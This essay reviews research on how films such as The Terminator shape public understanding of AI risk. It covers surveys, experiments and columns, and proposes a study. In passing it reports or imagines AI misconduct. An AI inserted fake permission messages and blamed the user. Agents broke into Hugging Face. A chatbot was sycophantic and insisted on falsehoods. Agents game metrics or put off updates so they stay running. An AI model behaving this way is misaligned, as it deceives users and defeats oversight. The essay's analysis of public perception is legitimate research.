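In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked a representative sample of 1,078 people in the UK how they would describe artificial intelligence to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42% gave a plausible definition, describing a computer that does something like thinking, learning or making decisions. Another 25% mentioned robots, which Cave and colleagues count as less accurate because many robots aren't very intelligent and an AI system doesn't have to act in the physical world.

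Asking people to define AI was a limited test of comprehension, since they could get the answer wrong. But someone can define AI correctly without knowing why an agent might avoid being switched off. The results also provide very little evidence about films. Only 14 people mentioned fiction in their answers, two of them *The Terminator*, and the researchers drew no conclusions from so few.

Cave and colleagues also asked whether people had heard that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Overall, 44% had, with 47% among people with higher incomes and more education and only 39% among people with less of both. They found this surprising, because tabloid newspapers often put a picture of a Terminator next to innocuous news about AI. Perhaps readers don't learn even the basic claim of an uprising story from these pictures. The statement also leaves out why computers would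 become more powerful and what they would do next, so having heard it doesn't show that someone understands an argument.

Nader, Toprac and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin looked directly for a link between films and understanding of AI. For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), they surveyed 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020. About 60% agreed that they understood what counts as AI. But when asked which of ten technologies were AI, only 47% picked digital recommendation systems, such as those that suggest what to watch next. At least a fifth of the people who said they understood therefore missed an example that many of them used every week. A third of the sample thought wireless networks were AI.

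That list is the closest thing in the survey to an exam. The hypotheses about films, however, concerned what people believed AI could do, and not how well they did on the list. People who named entertainment as a source of information about AI were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. Nader and colleagues did find a link with whether people thought the entertainment was realistic:

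| Share who think AI can... | Find AI on screen realistic | Find it unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |

Nader and colleagues treat all three differences as significant, but chance could easily produce a gap of five points between groups of this size (455 and 175 people). The other two gaps are larger and fit the complaint that spectacular stories distract people from ordinary harms. Another possible explanation is that people who pay little attention to AI both trust the films and overlook surveillance. Someone who ticks "take over the world" may be thinking of instrumental goals or of Skynet, and the answer doesn't show which.

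Before their survey, Nader and colleagues held discussion groups with film students, computer science students and university staff. They showed clips from *Terminator 2*, described Skynet and asked whether such a disaster was a justified worry. Only one person thought a doomsday was realistic, but that person considered the film's scenario less likely than an AI that is "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another way" destroying the world by accident while trying to optimise some product.

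This remark is very nearly the misalignment argument, and the speaker made it minutes after a clip of killer robots, so the clip evidently didn't stop them from making it. But the speaker had probably met the idea before, so the remark doesn't show that anyone learned it from the film. The others in the room had also seen the clips, and they said nothing like it.

### A film that made viewers feel clearer

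Only one experiment comes close to measuring what a film teaches people about intelligent machines, and the machine in it was friendly. For *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 29 students to watch *Robot and Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with failing memory gets a robot carer, and 27 to watch *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a film of the same year and length about a man who says he can travel through time.

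Afterwards, the students rated statements such as "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people". Those who had seen the robot film scored a point higher on a five-point scale, a big effect for a film of an hour and a half. The gap was almost as large when the students answered again about two weeks later. The film didn't make them any more willing to use such a robot overall, so a film can apparently make an idea seem clearer without making people like it more.

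However, Appel and colleagues measured how clear the idea felt to the students and did not ask them to name the chores. A film can make a wrong idea feel clear too, so viewers of *The Terminator* might leave equally confident that they know how an AI would turn on humanity.

*Robot and Frank* would have suited a proper test of comprehension. The robot's job is to keep Frank healthy, and it goes along with his burglaries because planning them keeps his mind active. It also tells him that its memory will be wiped if he doesn't look after himself, then admits that it said so to make him cooperate. A researcher could have asked the students why the robot helps a thief. Students who answered "because it likes him" would have learned something very different from those who answered "because the burglaries serve the goal it was given".

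### False facts from stories

Psychologists have run much stricter tests of what general knowledge people learn from fiction. In a typical experiment, people read short stories that contain some false statements about the real world, and later take a quiz. If a character mentions in passing that Sydney is the capital of Australia, some readers will give Sydney as the answer, even though the correct answer is fairly well known.

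Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, tried three ways to keep readers from learning errors from stories. Warning readers that the stories contained errors made no difference. Giving warned readers easier stories, written for eleven- and twelve-year-olds, to leave them more attention for spotting mistakes also made no difference. Having readers press a key whenever they noticed an error reduced the number of false answers, though some remained. According to Dreyer (2013), readers still repeated about 5% of the errors they had picked out themselves.

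People can check a story against what they know, but they don't seem to do it unless something keeps reminding them to, and few people do it while watching *The Matrix*.

Appel and colleagues describe experiments in which Rapp and others placed the same information in fantastic stories and in ordinary ones. Readers relied on the information less when the setting was fantastic, but they still relied on it.

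Andrew Butler's experiments with historical films found that only a warning about the exact error does much good. The Psychologist reports that some participants later remembered the film's false information as coming from the accurate text they had read. If the same thing happens with AI, someone who has seen *The Terminator* could hear a careful talk about misalignment and later recall the speaker saying that the machines would come to hate us.

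These results are better evidence than any of the surveys because participants were randomly assigned what they saw and the questions had right answers. But the samples were often small; one of Butler's studies had 54 undergraduates, according to Education Week (2009). Accounts also differ slightly on how much warnings help. Butler told Washington University in St. Louis that specific warnings "completely negated" the misleading effect, but according to the abstract of *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning*, they substantially reduced it. The second claim is safer, and it agrees with psychological research outside fiction. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), people kept reasoning from a statement after it was retracted, sometimes even when they remembered the retraction. Explaining this tendency to them in detail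 beforehand reduced it but did not eliminate it.

"Skynet attacked because it became self-aware" resembles the false facts in these experiments because it is a single statement about a cause. The argument that an AI with an unfinished task has a reason to stay switched on takes several steps, and nobody can learn it by replacing one answer with another. A reader who correctly rejects self-awareness as the cause may be left with no explanation. The experiments give good reason to think that people learn the wrong cause from films and that a precise correction can partly remove it, but they don't show whether people then understand the right one.

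### Arguments without an exam

Several researchers have presented people with arguments about AI risk. Almost all of them recorded whether people were persuaded.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of about 570 Americans in four rounds. People estimated how likely advanced AI was to wipe out or disempower humanity, then read one of eleven arguments. They answered whether they understood the argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the likelihood again.

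One of the eleven arguments in the poll was a dummy. The pollsters introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it contained only the claim that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Respondents rated it the third most compelling.

The dummy argument was an accidental test of comprehension, and the public seems to have failed it. Someone who follows an argument for human extinction should notice when it doesn't involve extinction. But some people may have meant that the dummy's claim about music was convincing, which it is. The dummy was also the third worst at raising people's estimates of the danger, so they weren't completely fooled. And the rankings are largely noise, since about 45 people read each argument in the main round and all the average ratings lay between 2 and 3.

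A high rating for an argument is weak evidence that the reader understood it. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their risk estimate from 26% to zero. In the first round, where each argument came with counterarguments, three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly on average. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and the rest left them unchanged.

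Kestin and Soares's *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising common objections, before the audience asked questions.

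The median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

This pattern could mean that newcomers learned something the experts already knew, or that they are easier to persuade. Kestin and Soares note that confidence rose along with the estimates and take this as a sign of greater clarity, but a good speaker can make people more confident whether or not they have understood the argument. The organisers could have distinguished these explanations by asking the audience a couple of questions on the way out, such as what might go wrong if an airline told an AI agent to reduce complaints.

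The audience had also chosen to attend an event about a book with that title, the comparison leaves out half of the roughly 180 people there, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. The results therefore describe an already sympathetic audience becoming more sympathetic, though none of this makes the figures wrong.

Experts are less familiar with the arguments than one might think. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with professional experience or graduate training in machine learning, about a tenth of those invited. According to the paper's summary, only 21% had "heard of" instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate goals. The full results are less stark, with 21% saying they knew the term well or fairly well and 63% having either never heard of it or only heard of it.

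Experts who don't know the term may still understand the idea. In the same survey, 51% agreed that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AI, so many accept the conclusion without recognising its name. But the word "spontaneously" makes this result hard to interpret, because someone who expects a machine to become conscious and want to live could agree as readily as someone who has worked through the coffee robot's incentives.

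Of the experts who knew the term, 29% thought future AI will be a tool without goals of its own, compared with 41% of those who didn't. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, and that cartoonish versions of the worry in public debate, such as *The Terminator*, may contribute to that unfamiliarity. Field didn't test this explanation. It may also be that worried experts read more about the subject.

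The last of these studies concerns phrases like "the model thinks". Many people say such phrases teach readers to think of machines as human, a complaint that critics often make about fiction too. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans several pages of neutral articles about either chatbots' language models or recommendation systems. Half read that the systems think and decide, while the other half read the same content with such words edited out. A separate group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

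The evidence favoured no effect from the human-sounding words on twelve of thirteen measures, including fear of losing control over AI, and was inconclusive on the other. The alarming articles made readers gloomier about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make it safe, but the evidence on whether they affected fear of losing control was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues conclude that a text's content may matter more than how human it makes the AI sound, at least in a single sitting.

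That is some evidence against the idea that any humanlike description of a machine undermines an explanation. But films make machines seem human through more than verbs. HAL, for example, pleads for his life in a soft voice, and Hou and colleagues did not test anything like that.

The study also collected some data on comprehension. Participants answered nine questions about the articles, and the researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven right. Among people who read about language models, 25 of 200 failed after reading the human-sounding version and 38 of 200 after reading the edited one. The difference could be due to chance, and answering questions about an article is easier than applying its argument elsewhere. But if the difference is real, describing a machine in human terms makes a text slightly easier to follow, which would count against banning such language to help the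 public understand.

### An experiment that would measure it

A decisive experiment would combine methods from most of these studies. Participants would be randomly assigned to watch twenty minutes of either a film about a machine uprising, such as *The Terminator*, or an equally exciting film with no machines in it. Everyone would then read the same page about the programmer's coding agent and the tests and schedule it edited.

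For half of each group, again chosen at random, the page includes a paragraph that compares the agent with the film. Butler's results suggest that this paragraph should follow the pattern that Scientific American's *We're Only Human* describes as "the film says this, but in fact it's that". It might contrast Skynet, which attacks after becoming self-aware, with the agent, which changes the schedule only because its tests are unfinished. The other participants read a paragraph of the same length about the history of software testing. Nearly everybody knows roughly what happens in *The Terminator*, so the comparison will make sense even to people who have just watched something else.

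A week later, everyone gets a dozen new cases. In one set, a delivery company tells an AI agent to cut the number of parcels recorded as late:

- The agent marks parcels as delivered when the van leaves the depot.
- It keeps postponing a software update that would take it offline for an hour in the busiest week.
- It sends parcels for Newport in Wales to Newport on the Isle of Wight.
- It answers customers rudely but gets their parcels to them on time.

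Participants explain in their own words why each event happened, say what the agent might do next and choose a change that would help. Two markers who don't know which film each participant saw score the answers against a key written in advance. They also count how often participants mention hatred or a machine becoming conscious.

The case of the parcels for Newport is meant to catch people who have learned to say "it's gaming the target" about everything. The rude agent is included because someone who expects malice should find it the most alarming of the four. Questions about concern come last, and separately, so that a person who understands every case but isn't worried still gets full marks. A small pilot should first check whether the page teaches anything. If readers do no better than people who never saw it, the page hasn't given them any understanding that a film could help or hinder.

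How many people would this take? Researchers usually express an effect as a fraction of the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small but worth knowing about. It would lift a middling participant past about 8% of the others. By the usual conventions, an experiment should have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists (its power) and only a 5% chance of announcing one that doesn't (its significance level). The number of people needed in each of two groups is then

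n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the size of the effect, 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. With d = 0.2 this gives 392. The four groups can share the work, because half of all participants watch the uprising film whatever they read afterwards, and half read the comparison whatever they watched. So 784 people in total, 196 in each group, are enough to estimate both average effects.

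They are not enough to show whether the comparison works differently for people who have just seen the film. This difference between two differences is called an interaction. Suppose the uprising film lowers scores by 0.1 standard deviations among people who read no comparison and raises them by 0.1 among people who read one. The film's average effect is then zero, but the interaction is 0.2. Estimating the interaction involves the random error of four averages instead of two, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4, and each of the four groups needs 784 people.

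| Effect to detect | People in each of four groups | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of film or comparison, 0.2 | 196 | 784 |
| Interaction of 0.2 | 784 | 3,136 |
| Interaction of 0.1 | 3,136 | 12,544 |

The bottom row matters because a comparison might only halve the harm a film does. If the film lowers scores by 0.2 without the comparison and by 0.1 with it, the interaction is 0.1, and the experiment needs four times as many participants as it would if the comparison removed all the harm. By the same arithmetic, Appel and colleagues' study, with 56 students, could reliably detect only effects of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more.

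The experiment needs 3,136 people to finish, and some won't come back after a week. If a fifth drop out, the researchers must recruit 3,920. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 for a session of about 40 minutes. At that rate, paying 3,920 people would cost about $65,000, a small fraction of what Google and XPRIZE have put into hopeful films.

The three views of fiction lead to different predictions. If fiction hinders understanding, people who watched the uprising film and read no comparison should score lowest and mention hatred and awakening most. If skluug and Yglesias are right, the comparison should raise scores, probably most among people who have just watched the film. If fiction makes little difference, all four groups should score about the same. With more than 3,000 people, that result would be informative, because the study could detect average effects as small as 0.1.

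The experiment would leave part of the question unanswered because researchers can't randomly assign people to grow up without *The Terminator*. It would measure only what a fresh viewing adds to the impressions people already have. For people writing explanations of AI risk, the average effect of the comparison is the useful result, because they can decide whether to mention the film but have no control over what readers have seen. Measuring that effect would also take fewer participants, at 784.

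If money is left over, Disney's version of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* would be worth adding as a third story. It is short, most people know it, and its broom behaves far more like the coding agent than Skynet does. Two more groups of 784, one with a comparison and one without, would cost roughly another $26,000 before accounting for dropouts.

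## Whether resemblance to fiction leads people to dismiss a warning

The town councillor who threw away the letter about AI agents said "that's *The Terminator*" and read no further. An experiment on comprehension would not detect this kind of dismissal, because he had not read enough of the letter to misunderstand it. The likeness to the film may have made him reject a warning that he would otherwise have considered. Or he may already have thought that AI was harmless, or that the council had more urgent problems, and named the film because it was the quickest way to say so.

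A man who throws away a letter warning about AI and remarks that it sounds like a film may have been put off by the resemblance, or he may have had other reasons. People who write such letters need to know which. If the resemblance put him off, he might consider a letter that made the same argument without reminding him of a film. If he had other reasons, he would throw that letter away too and make a different remark.

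People who warn about AI say that others often dismiss their warnings as science fiction. A commentator in Fortune (2026), who has warned about rogue AI for more than a decade, writes that "The standard response was: science fiction." This is good evidence that people respond this way, but the person hearing the response can't tell why they disbelieve the warning. Charli Carpenter's survey experiment came closer to testing the cause, and found no sign that the name "killer robots" made Americans take autonomous weapons less seriously. However, her respondents were judging weapons, not a warning about misalignment.

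### Sixty students in Budapest

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) studied how non-experts use science fiction when they think about AI. They interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, half between October 2021 and April 2022 and half between October 2024 and February 2025. None was studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very good and a very bad future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

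Fifty of the 60 interviewees mentioned science fiction unprompted. They described bad futures easily, drawing mostly on films. About a third gave a title instead of a description, trusting the interviewer to know the plot. One student, asked to describe a bad future, answered "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were vaguer, or consisted of robots doing the washing-up. Even people who had never watched the films knew what happens in them. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

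Only eight students thought science fiction had not influenced them, and seven of those eight had brought it up unprompted. In Hughes and Kitzinger's British discussion groups, by contrast, most people denied any influence. But whether someone mentions a film is a poor measure of its influence on them, for the reasons Kitzinger gave.

Only two of the students considered science fiction highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. Most saw some truth in it, or as one put it, "a little bit of truth" that the films had "terribly amplified". They also understood that films exaggerate because a film without a conflict would have no audience. If most people think the films are partly right, a warning's resemblance to a film doesn't automatically make it seem ridiculous to them.

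The students tended to accept that the danger could be real but place it in the far future, which is called temporal distancing. They thought the very bad futures might partly come true, but in 100 to 200 years. A student who thinks this way might agree with every step of the argument about instrumental goals and still see no reason for anyone alive today to act on it, which would be sensible if she were right about the date.

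But the students had little to base a date on. In the first round of interviews, they often assumed that AI would not produce real art for the foreseeable future, if ever. Three years later, that assumption had largely disappeared, and some students worried that AI was already taking over artists' work. The interviewers had also asked them to imagine the world 50 to 100 years ahead, which may have encouraged everyone to think in centuries, although the students' own dates for disaster were even later.

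A few students showed what Vicsek and Pinter call a "boomerang effect". They found the films so relentlessly gloomy that they reacted against them and became more favourable to AI. This is the closest example in the interviews of resemblance causing disbelief, because the films themselves seem to have pushed people away from their message. But the students were reacting to films, and nobody knows whether they would react the same way to a researcher describing a coding agent. They were also describing their own past changes of mind, which people often remember badly. If the effect is real, it might help explain why experimenters find almost no average effect of Terminators on opinion.

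Using chatbots changed what the students talked about. In 2021–22 many had tried nothing more advanced than Siri, which they didn't regard as real AI, so they drew mostly on films. By 2024–25 many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by machines. Some felt that using AI had shown them how much the films exaggerate. Others thought that if ChatGPT could already talk so fluently, the films might not be so far-fetched. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed different students in each round, so part of the change could come from who took part, but ChatGPT seems the most likely cause.

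In their discussion, Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI "precisely because they resemble sci-fi plots". They offer this as an implication of the interviews but did not measure it. The interviewers asked students about films and imagined futures, but did not show them a real warning to see how they would respond. A student who thinks *The Matrix* is exaggerated may still accept what researchers say about AI.

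Vicsek and Pinter also worry that vivid, distant disasters draw attention away from current problems. But according to the University of Zurich, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in experiments that people who read apocalyptic warnings about AI stayed just as alert to its present harms.

### Why some Americans disagreed in 2023

Researchers can find out why people disbelieve a warning by showing them a real one and asking. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a follow-up in which another 1,101 American adults gave their reasons in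 their own words. Of these, 342 disagreed with the statement. Two researchers sorted their answers by theme, and some answers fitted more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | 123 |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | 80 |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | 74 |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% | 30 |
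| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI isn't capable of it (not sentient, for example) | 5% | 17 |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | 10 |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | 2 |

About 123 people said other problems mattered more, and about ten mentioned science fiction. Those ten and the 80 who denied that AI would cause extinction add up to at most about 90 people, which is still fewer than 123. Some of the 80 also believed AI was dangerous in other ways. One thought governments using AI against their own people were a much bigger threat than a rogue AI.

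The few who mentioned fiction made different points. One offered a theory about why others are afraid, writing that "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies". Another pointed out that a topic's popularity in fiction doesn't make it likely to become reality, which is true, but the statement hadn't appealed to fiction. A third said that AI wouldn't take over as it does in the movies, then gave a separate reason, that computers "work off programs". Elsewhere in the sample, someone who called the danger "catastrophic fairy tales" had already explained that humans create and program AI and that it has no conscience. The last two answers, at least, each include an objection that doesn't depend on the comparison to fiction.

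Temporal distancing also appears in these answers, mostly without any mention of a film. People said that AI was decades or a century away from being dangerous, or that Siri couldn't even take dictation reliably. One recalled writing a research paper in 1984, the year *The Terminator* came out, about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". That person had stopped believing the warnings because an earlier one hadn't come true. The students in Budapest placed scenarios they knew from films far in the future, but people evidently do this with AI disasters for other reasons too.

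These figures probably understate the use of the phrase in ordinary life. The statement invites people to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and many did. It doesn't mention robots, self-awareness or refusal to be switched off, so it hardly resembles a film plot. A letter about agents that resist shutdown might have drawn more than ten remarks about science fiction. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may not know their real reasons and may make up respectable ones afterwards. "I think climate change is a closer problem" sounds more thoughtful than "that's *The Terminator*", even if the speaker had the film in mind. The sample came from an online panel and wasn't weighted to match the population.

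Films may also have shaped the objections of some respondents who didn't mention them. One person thought that AI had no reason to take over because it doesn't "experience actual emotion". Others said that it would need consciousness or a physical body. These are fair objections to an uprising story, but the misalignment argument doesn't require emotion, consciousness or a body. Another respondent admitted to not understanding AI well and asked why people couldn't just shut the computer off. Someone who knew Stuart Russell's coffee robot example might still think that shutting it off would work, but would know why the question is hard. These people may have rejected a film's argument because they thought it was the researchers' argument. If so, fiction caused some disbelief by giving them the wrong idea of the argument, and deleting the word "Terminator" from a warning would not help them.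 This is a guess, because the respondents didn't say where they got their picture of a dangerous AI.

### Two columnists and the same film

The columnist Steven Greenhut wrote *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI* for the Orange County Register in September 2026, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, republished it. The headline reads like a longer version of the councillor's remark, although "yet" makes it closer to temporal distancing. Greenhut sounds more worried in the column itself than in the headline.

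Greenhut was responding to a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". A colleague had put the chance of human extinction above 10%, odds that Greenhut doesn't like. He had also found his own conversations with an AI agent "downright creepy". It flattered him about a car he might buy, took his side in a dispute, and turned harsh when he asked for the plain truth. It also insisted on a false claim about a book after he told it he was the book's author.

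His reasons for not acting on the warnings are about government:

- California's new AI laws will produce lawsuits and red tape, and will protect big companies from startups.
- Officials who struggle to modernise the computers at the Department of Motor Vehicles can't control systems that baffle their own makers.
- Every technology has good and bad sides, and people should manage the bad while making use of the good.

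None of these reasons depends on a film or shows that AI is safe. The point about the Department of Motor Vehicles is closer to a reason for alarm. If nobody understands these systems and no government can control them, readers might relax because worrying is useless, but they would have no reason to think the danger is small.

Greenhut also uses the film for several other purposes. He opens by joking that those "steeped in dystopian movies" could easily start thinking about a bunker, which makes fear of AI, including his own, look a little silly. Then he turns to a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that counted 1,664 incidents in 2026 in which people lost control of an AI system. In one, an AI inserted messages giving itself permission and told the user that the user had written them. Greenhut thinks the report reads like the scene just before Skynet becomes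 self-aware, and this comparison makes the warning more alarming. Later he supports his view that control is hopeless by recalling that nobody could shut down Skynet and that a system called Legion replaced it. Both details come from sequels to the 1984 film.

He does skip the reasons behind the warning. He describes the faked permission but doesn't ask why an AI system would do such a thing, and his list of possible doomsdays begins with AI gaining "awareness", which is the cause in the film but not the one the researchers give. This is a gap in his understanding, but his case against regulation would be the same without it.

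In *Don't Expect Government To Save You From the Terminator*, an earlier column for Reason written after the launch of ChatGPT, Greenhut began with the minute at which Skynet wakes up. He predicted that governments would be no more successful at controlling AI than the film's officials were at shutting Skynet down, and ended by asking what AI would be like in a few years if it was already this good. He used the same film and expressed the same distrust of government as in the later column, but didn't suggest that anyone should relax. His distrust seems to shape how he reads the film rather than come from it.

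Another columnist, Lowry (2026), relies on the film more heavily. In *Will AI destroy humanity?*, Lowry argues that catastrophe is implausible partly because everyone has seen how *The Terminator* ends, so nobody would be foolish enough to give an AI control of nuclear weapons. Lowry is arguing from the film, treating it as a warning that people have heeded rather than a reason to laugh. But Lowry assumes that an AI would have to be given dangerous access, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face got in without being given it.

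Lowry's other reasons have little to do with fiction. He says that chatbots still get baseball rosters wrong, that he can't see how an AI would kill everyone, that China would cheat on any deal to slow down, and that AI will be needed for defence against AI. He also suggests unplugging a rogue system, then notes in brackets that Skynet decided people were a threat only after they tried to deactivate it. That is very nearly the argument about shutdown, but he doesn't apply it to his own proposal. He says that we aren't "living in the plot of 'The Terminator'" only at the end, as a conclusion, after giving half a dozen reasons, some better than others.

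### When the likeness makes people worry

People who take a warning seriously can also use the comparison. *James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) reports that "Skynet Day" became shorthand for 22 July 2026, the day after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Kellman and Bahr say that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand", but they treat the likeness as a reason to pay attention. They also quote a Reddit user who responded to news of Lavender, an Israeli system that ranks people by how likely they are to be militants, by writing "Skynet is Here". They don't show how many people talk like this, but even a few examples show that people can see a resemblance to the film without dismissing the warning.

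In the summer of 2026, journalists compared a real incident to Skynet. If resemblance to fiction generally led people to dismiss warnings, many should have done so then. Two months later, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 25% were not. The 25% can't be compared with the 26% who disagreed with the extinction statement in 2023, because being "somewhat concerned" is a weaker position than ranking AI with nuclear war. The poll also didn't measure whether the Skynet comparisons made people more or less concerned, but it does show that most Americans were not dismissing the danger.

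On this evidence, people who say "it's just sci-fi" are more often expressing disbelief than explaining what caused it. Few people cite fiction when asked why they doubt warnings about AI, and those who do often have another objection. People who are worried about AI also cite the same films to express their concern.

The evidence is weakest for people like the councillor. Rethink Priorities asked its participants for reasons, and newspaper columnists are expected to give them, so both groups had an occasion to come up with some. The councillor has forty letters on his desk and doesn't have to justify ignoring one, so he might skip a letter just because it reminds him of a film. Mauricio worries about busy engineers and officials making exactly this kind of decision, which interviews and opinion polls are poor ways to study. Researchers could send several hundred councillors otherwise identical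 letters, half of them mentioning Skynet, and count the replies to each version.

Until someone tests whether resemblance to fiction leads people to dismiss a warning, anyone writing to a councillor about the dangers of AI would be unwise to rely on leaving out "The Terminator". Leaving it out won't persuade a councillor who thinks that the roads matter more, or that AI won't be dangerous for a century. The letter would also have to explain why the problem can't wait.

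## Framings tested on the public

Another letter to the councillor could open with an expert's warning, a real incident, the jobs that people in the town might lose, or an admission that the subject sounds like a film. Researchers call this choice framing. Several groups have tested framings of AI risk on the public, and in the summer of 2026 one group deliberately brought up science fiction.

### Two scripts in one summer

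The research firm Engagious ran two rounds of dial-test focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about what they heard.

In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, Engagious argued that people should worry about a catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of one. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives didn't.

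For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the break-in at Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. The new script also acknowledged the "science fiction" and "Hollywood" character of the risk. Participants responded by naming films and series themselves, including *2001*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible*, *Maximum Overdrive* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. They no longer thought warnings about the future were implausible fearmongering.

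This is close to Matt Yglesias's recommendation to agree that AI risk is like the film and then explain what is real. It also shows that people can take a warning seriously even when it is compared to Hollywood. But these people had agreed to sit and listen, so the result is weak evidence about a busy official who stops reading at the word "Terminator".

The focus groups also can't show which change to the script made the difference. Engagious added the incident and the reference to science fiction and removed the executives, all at the same time. Conservatives who distrust Sam Altman might have preferred any script that left him out. In the part about present problems, Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is "dehumanizing", which was much better received. Engagious had expected that agreeing with people about present problems would make them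 more willing to believe in future ones, so even this edit could have affected the result.

No control group heard the July script in August, and reactions to it might have changed by then anyway. The memo doesn't give the number of participants, but focus groups are small, and one talkative person who mentions *The Terminator* can get everyone else talking about it.

Engagious thinks the real incident made the difference, and that mentioning Hollywood may explain why people named so many films. The incident seems the more likely explanation, because a break-in, unlike a comparison with Hollywood, is evidence that AI systems can escape. Mentioning Hollywood may still have helped by answering an objection before anybody raised it, or it may have done a little harm that the incident outweighed. To find out, Engagious would need to assign people at random to four scripts that include the incident,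 the reference to science fiction, both, or neither.

The memo lists the titles of the films but not what participants thought they had in common with the incident, so the list shows little about what participants understood. Someone who mentioned *2001* may have noticed that HAL, like the agents at Hugging Face, was pursuing a task that people had given it. In *Maximum Overdrive*, however, machines start killing people when the Earth passes through a comet's tail, which has nothing to do with badly chosen goals.

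Engagious also tested six policies, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch". In the first round, participants supported all six whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but were more open to the specific rules. Campaigners who only want support for those rules may therefore not need to convince anyone, through film or otherwise, that AI could escape human control.

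### Whether extinction crowds out other worries

Engagious talked about jobs, privacy and harm to children before it mentioned any catastrophe. Critics of extinction warnings would approve of this order, because they fear that dramatic warnings make people forget present harms. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* accuses AI executives of shifting attention to potential threats and of relying more on "the popular images of Terminator and The Matrix" than on facts.

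Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI make readers less concerned about its immediate harms. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. They publicly registered their predictions before each experiment so that they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

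Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about one of three topics: AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. To keep the headlines consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real ones in the style of the *New York Times*. Everyone then rated either how capable AI was of causing various outcomes or how likely and serious those outcomes were.

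The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. In the first and third experiments, readers rated AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than the control group did. They did not become consistently less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the first experiment, they rated AI slightly more capable of causing present harms.

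One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, enough for three or four to look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed significance. The third and largest experiment showed no such drop.

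In the third experiment, people in every group thought present harms were more likely than extinction, and reading five headlines didn't reverse that order. This is a good reason to doubt that an article about extinction makes its readers indifferent to discrimination, though ten years of such articles might.

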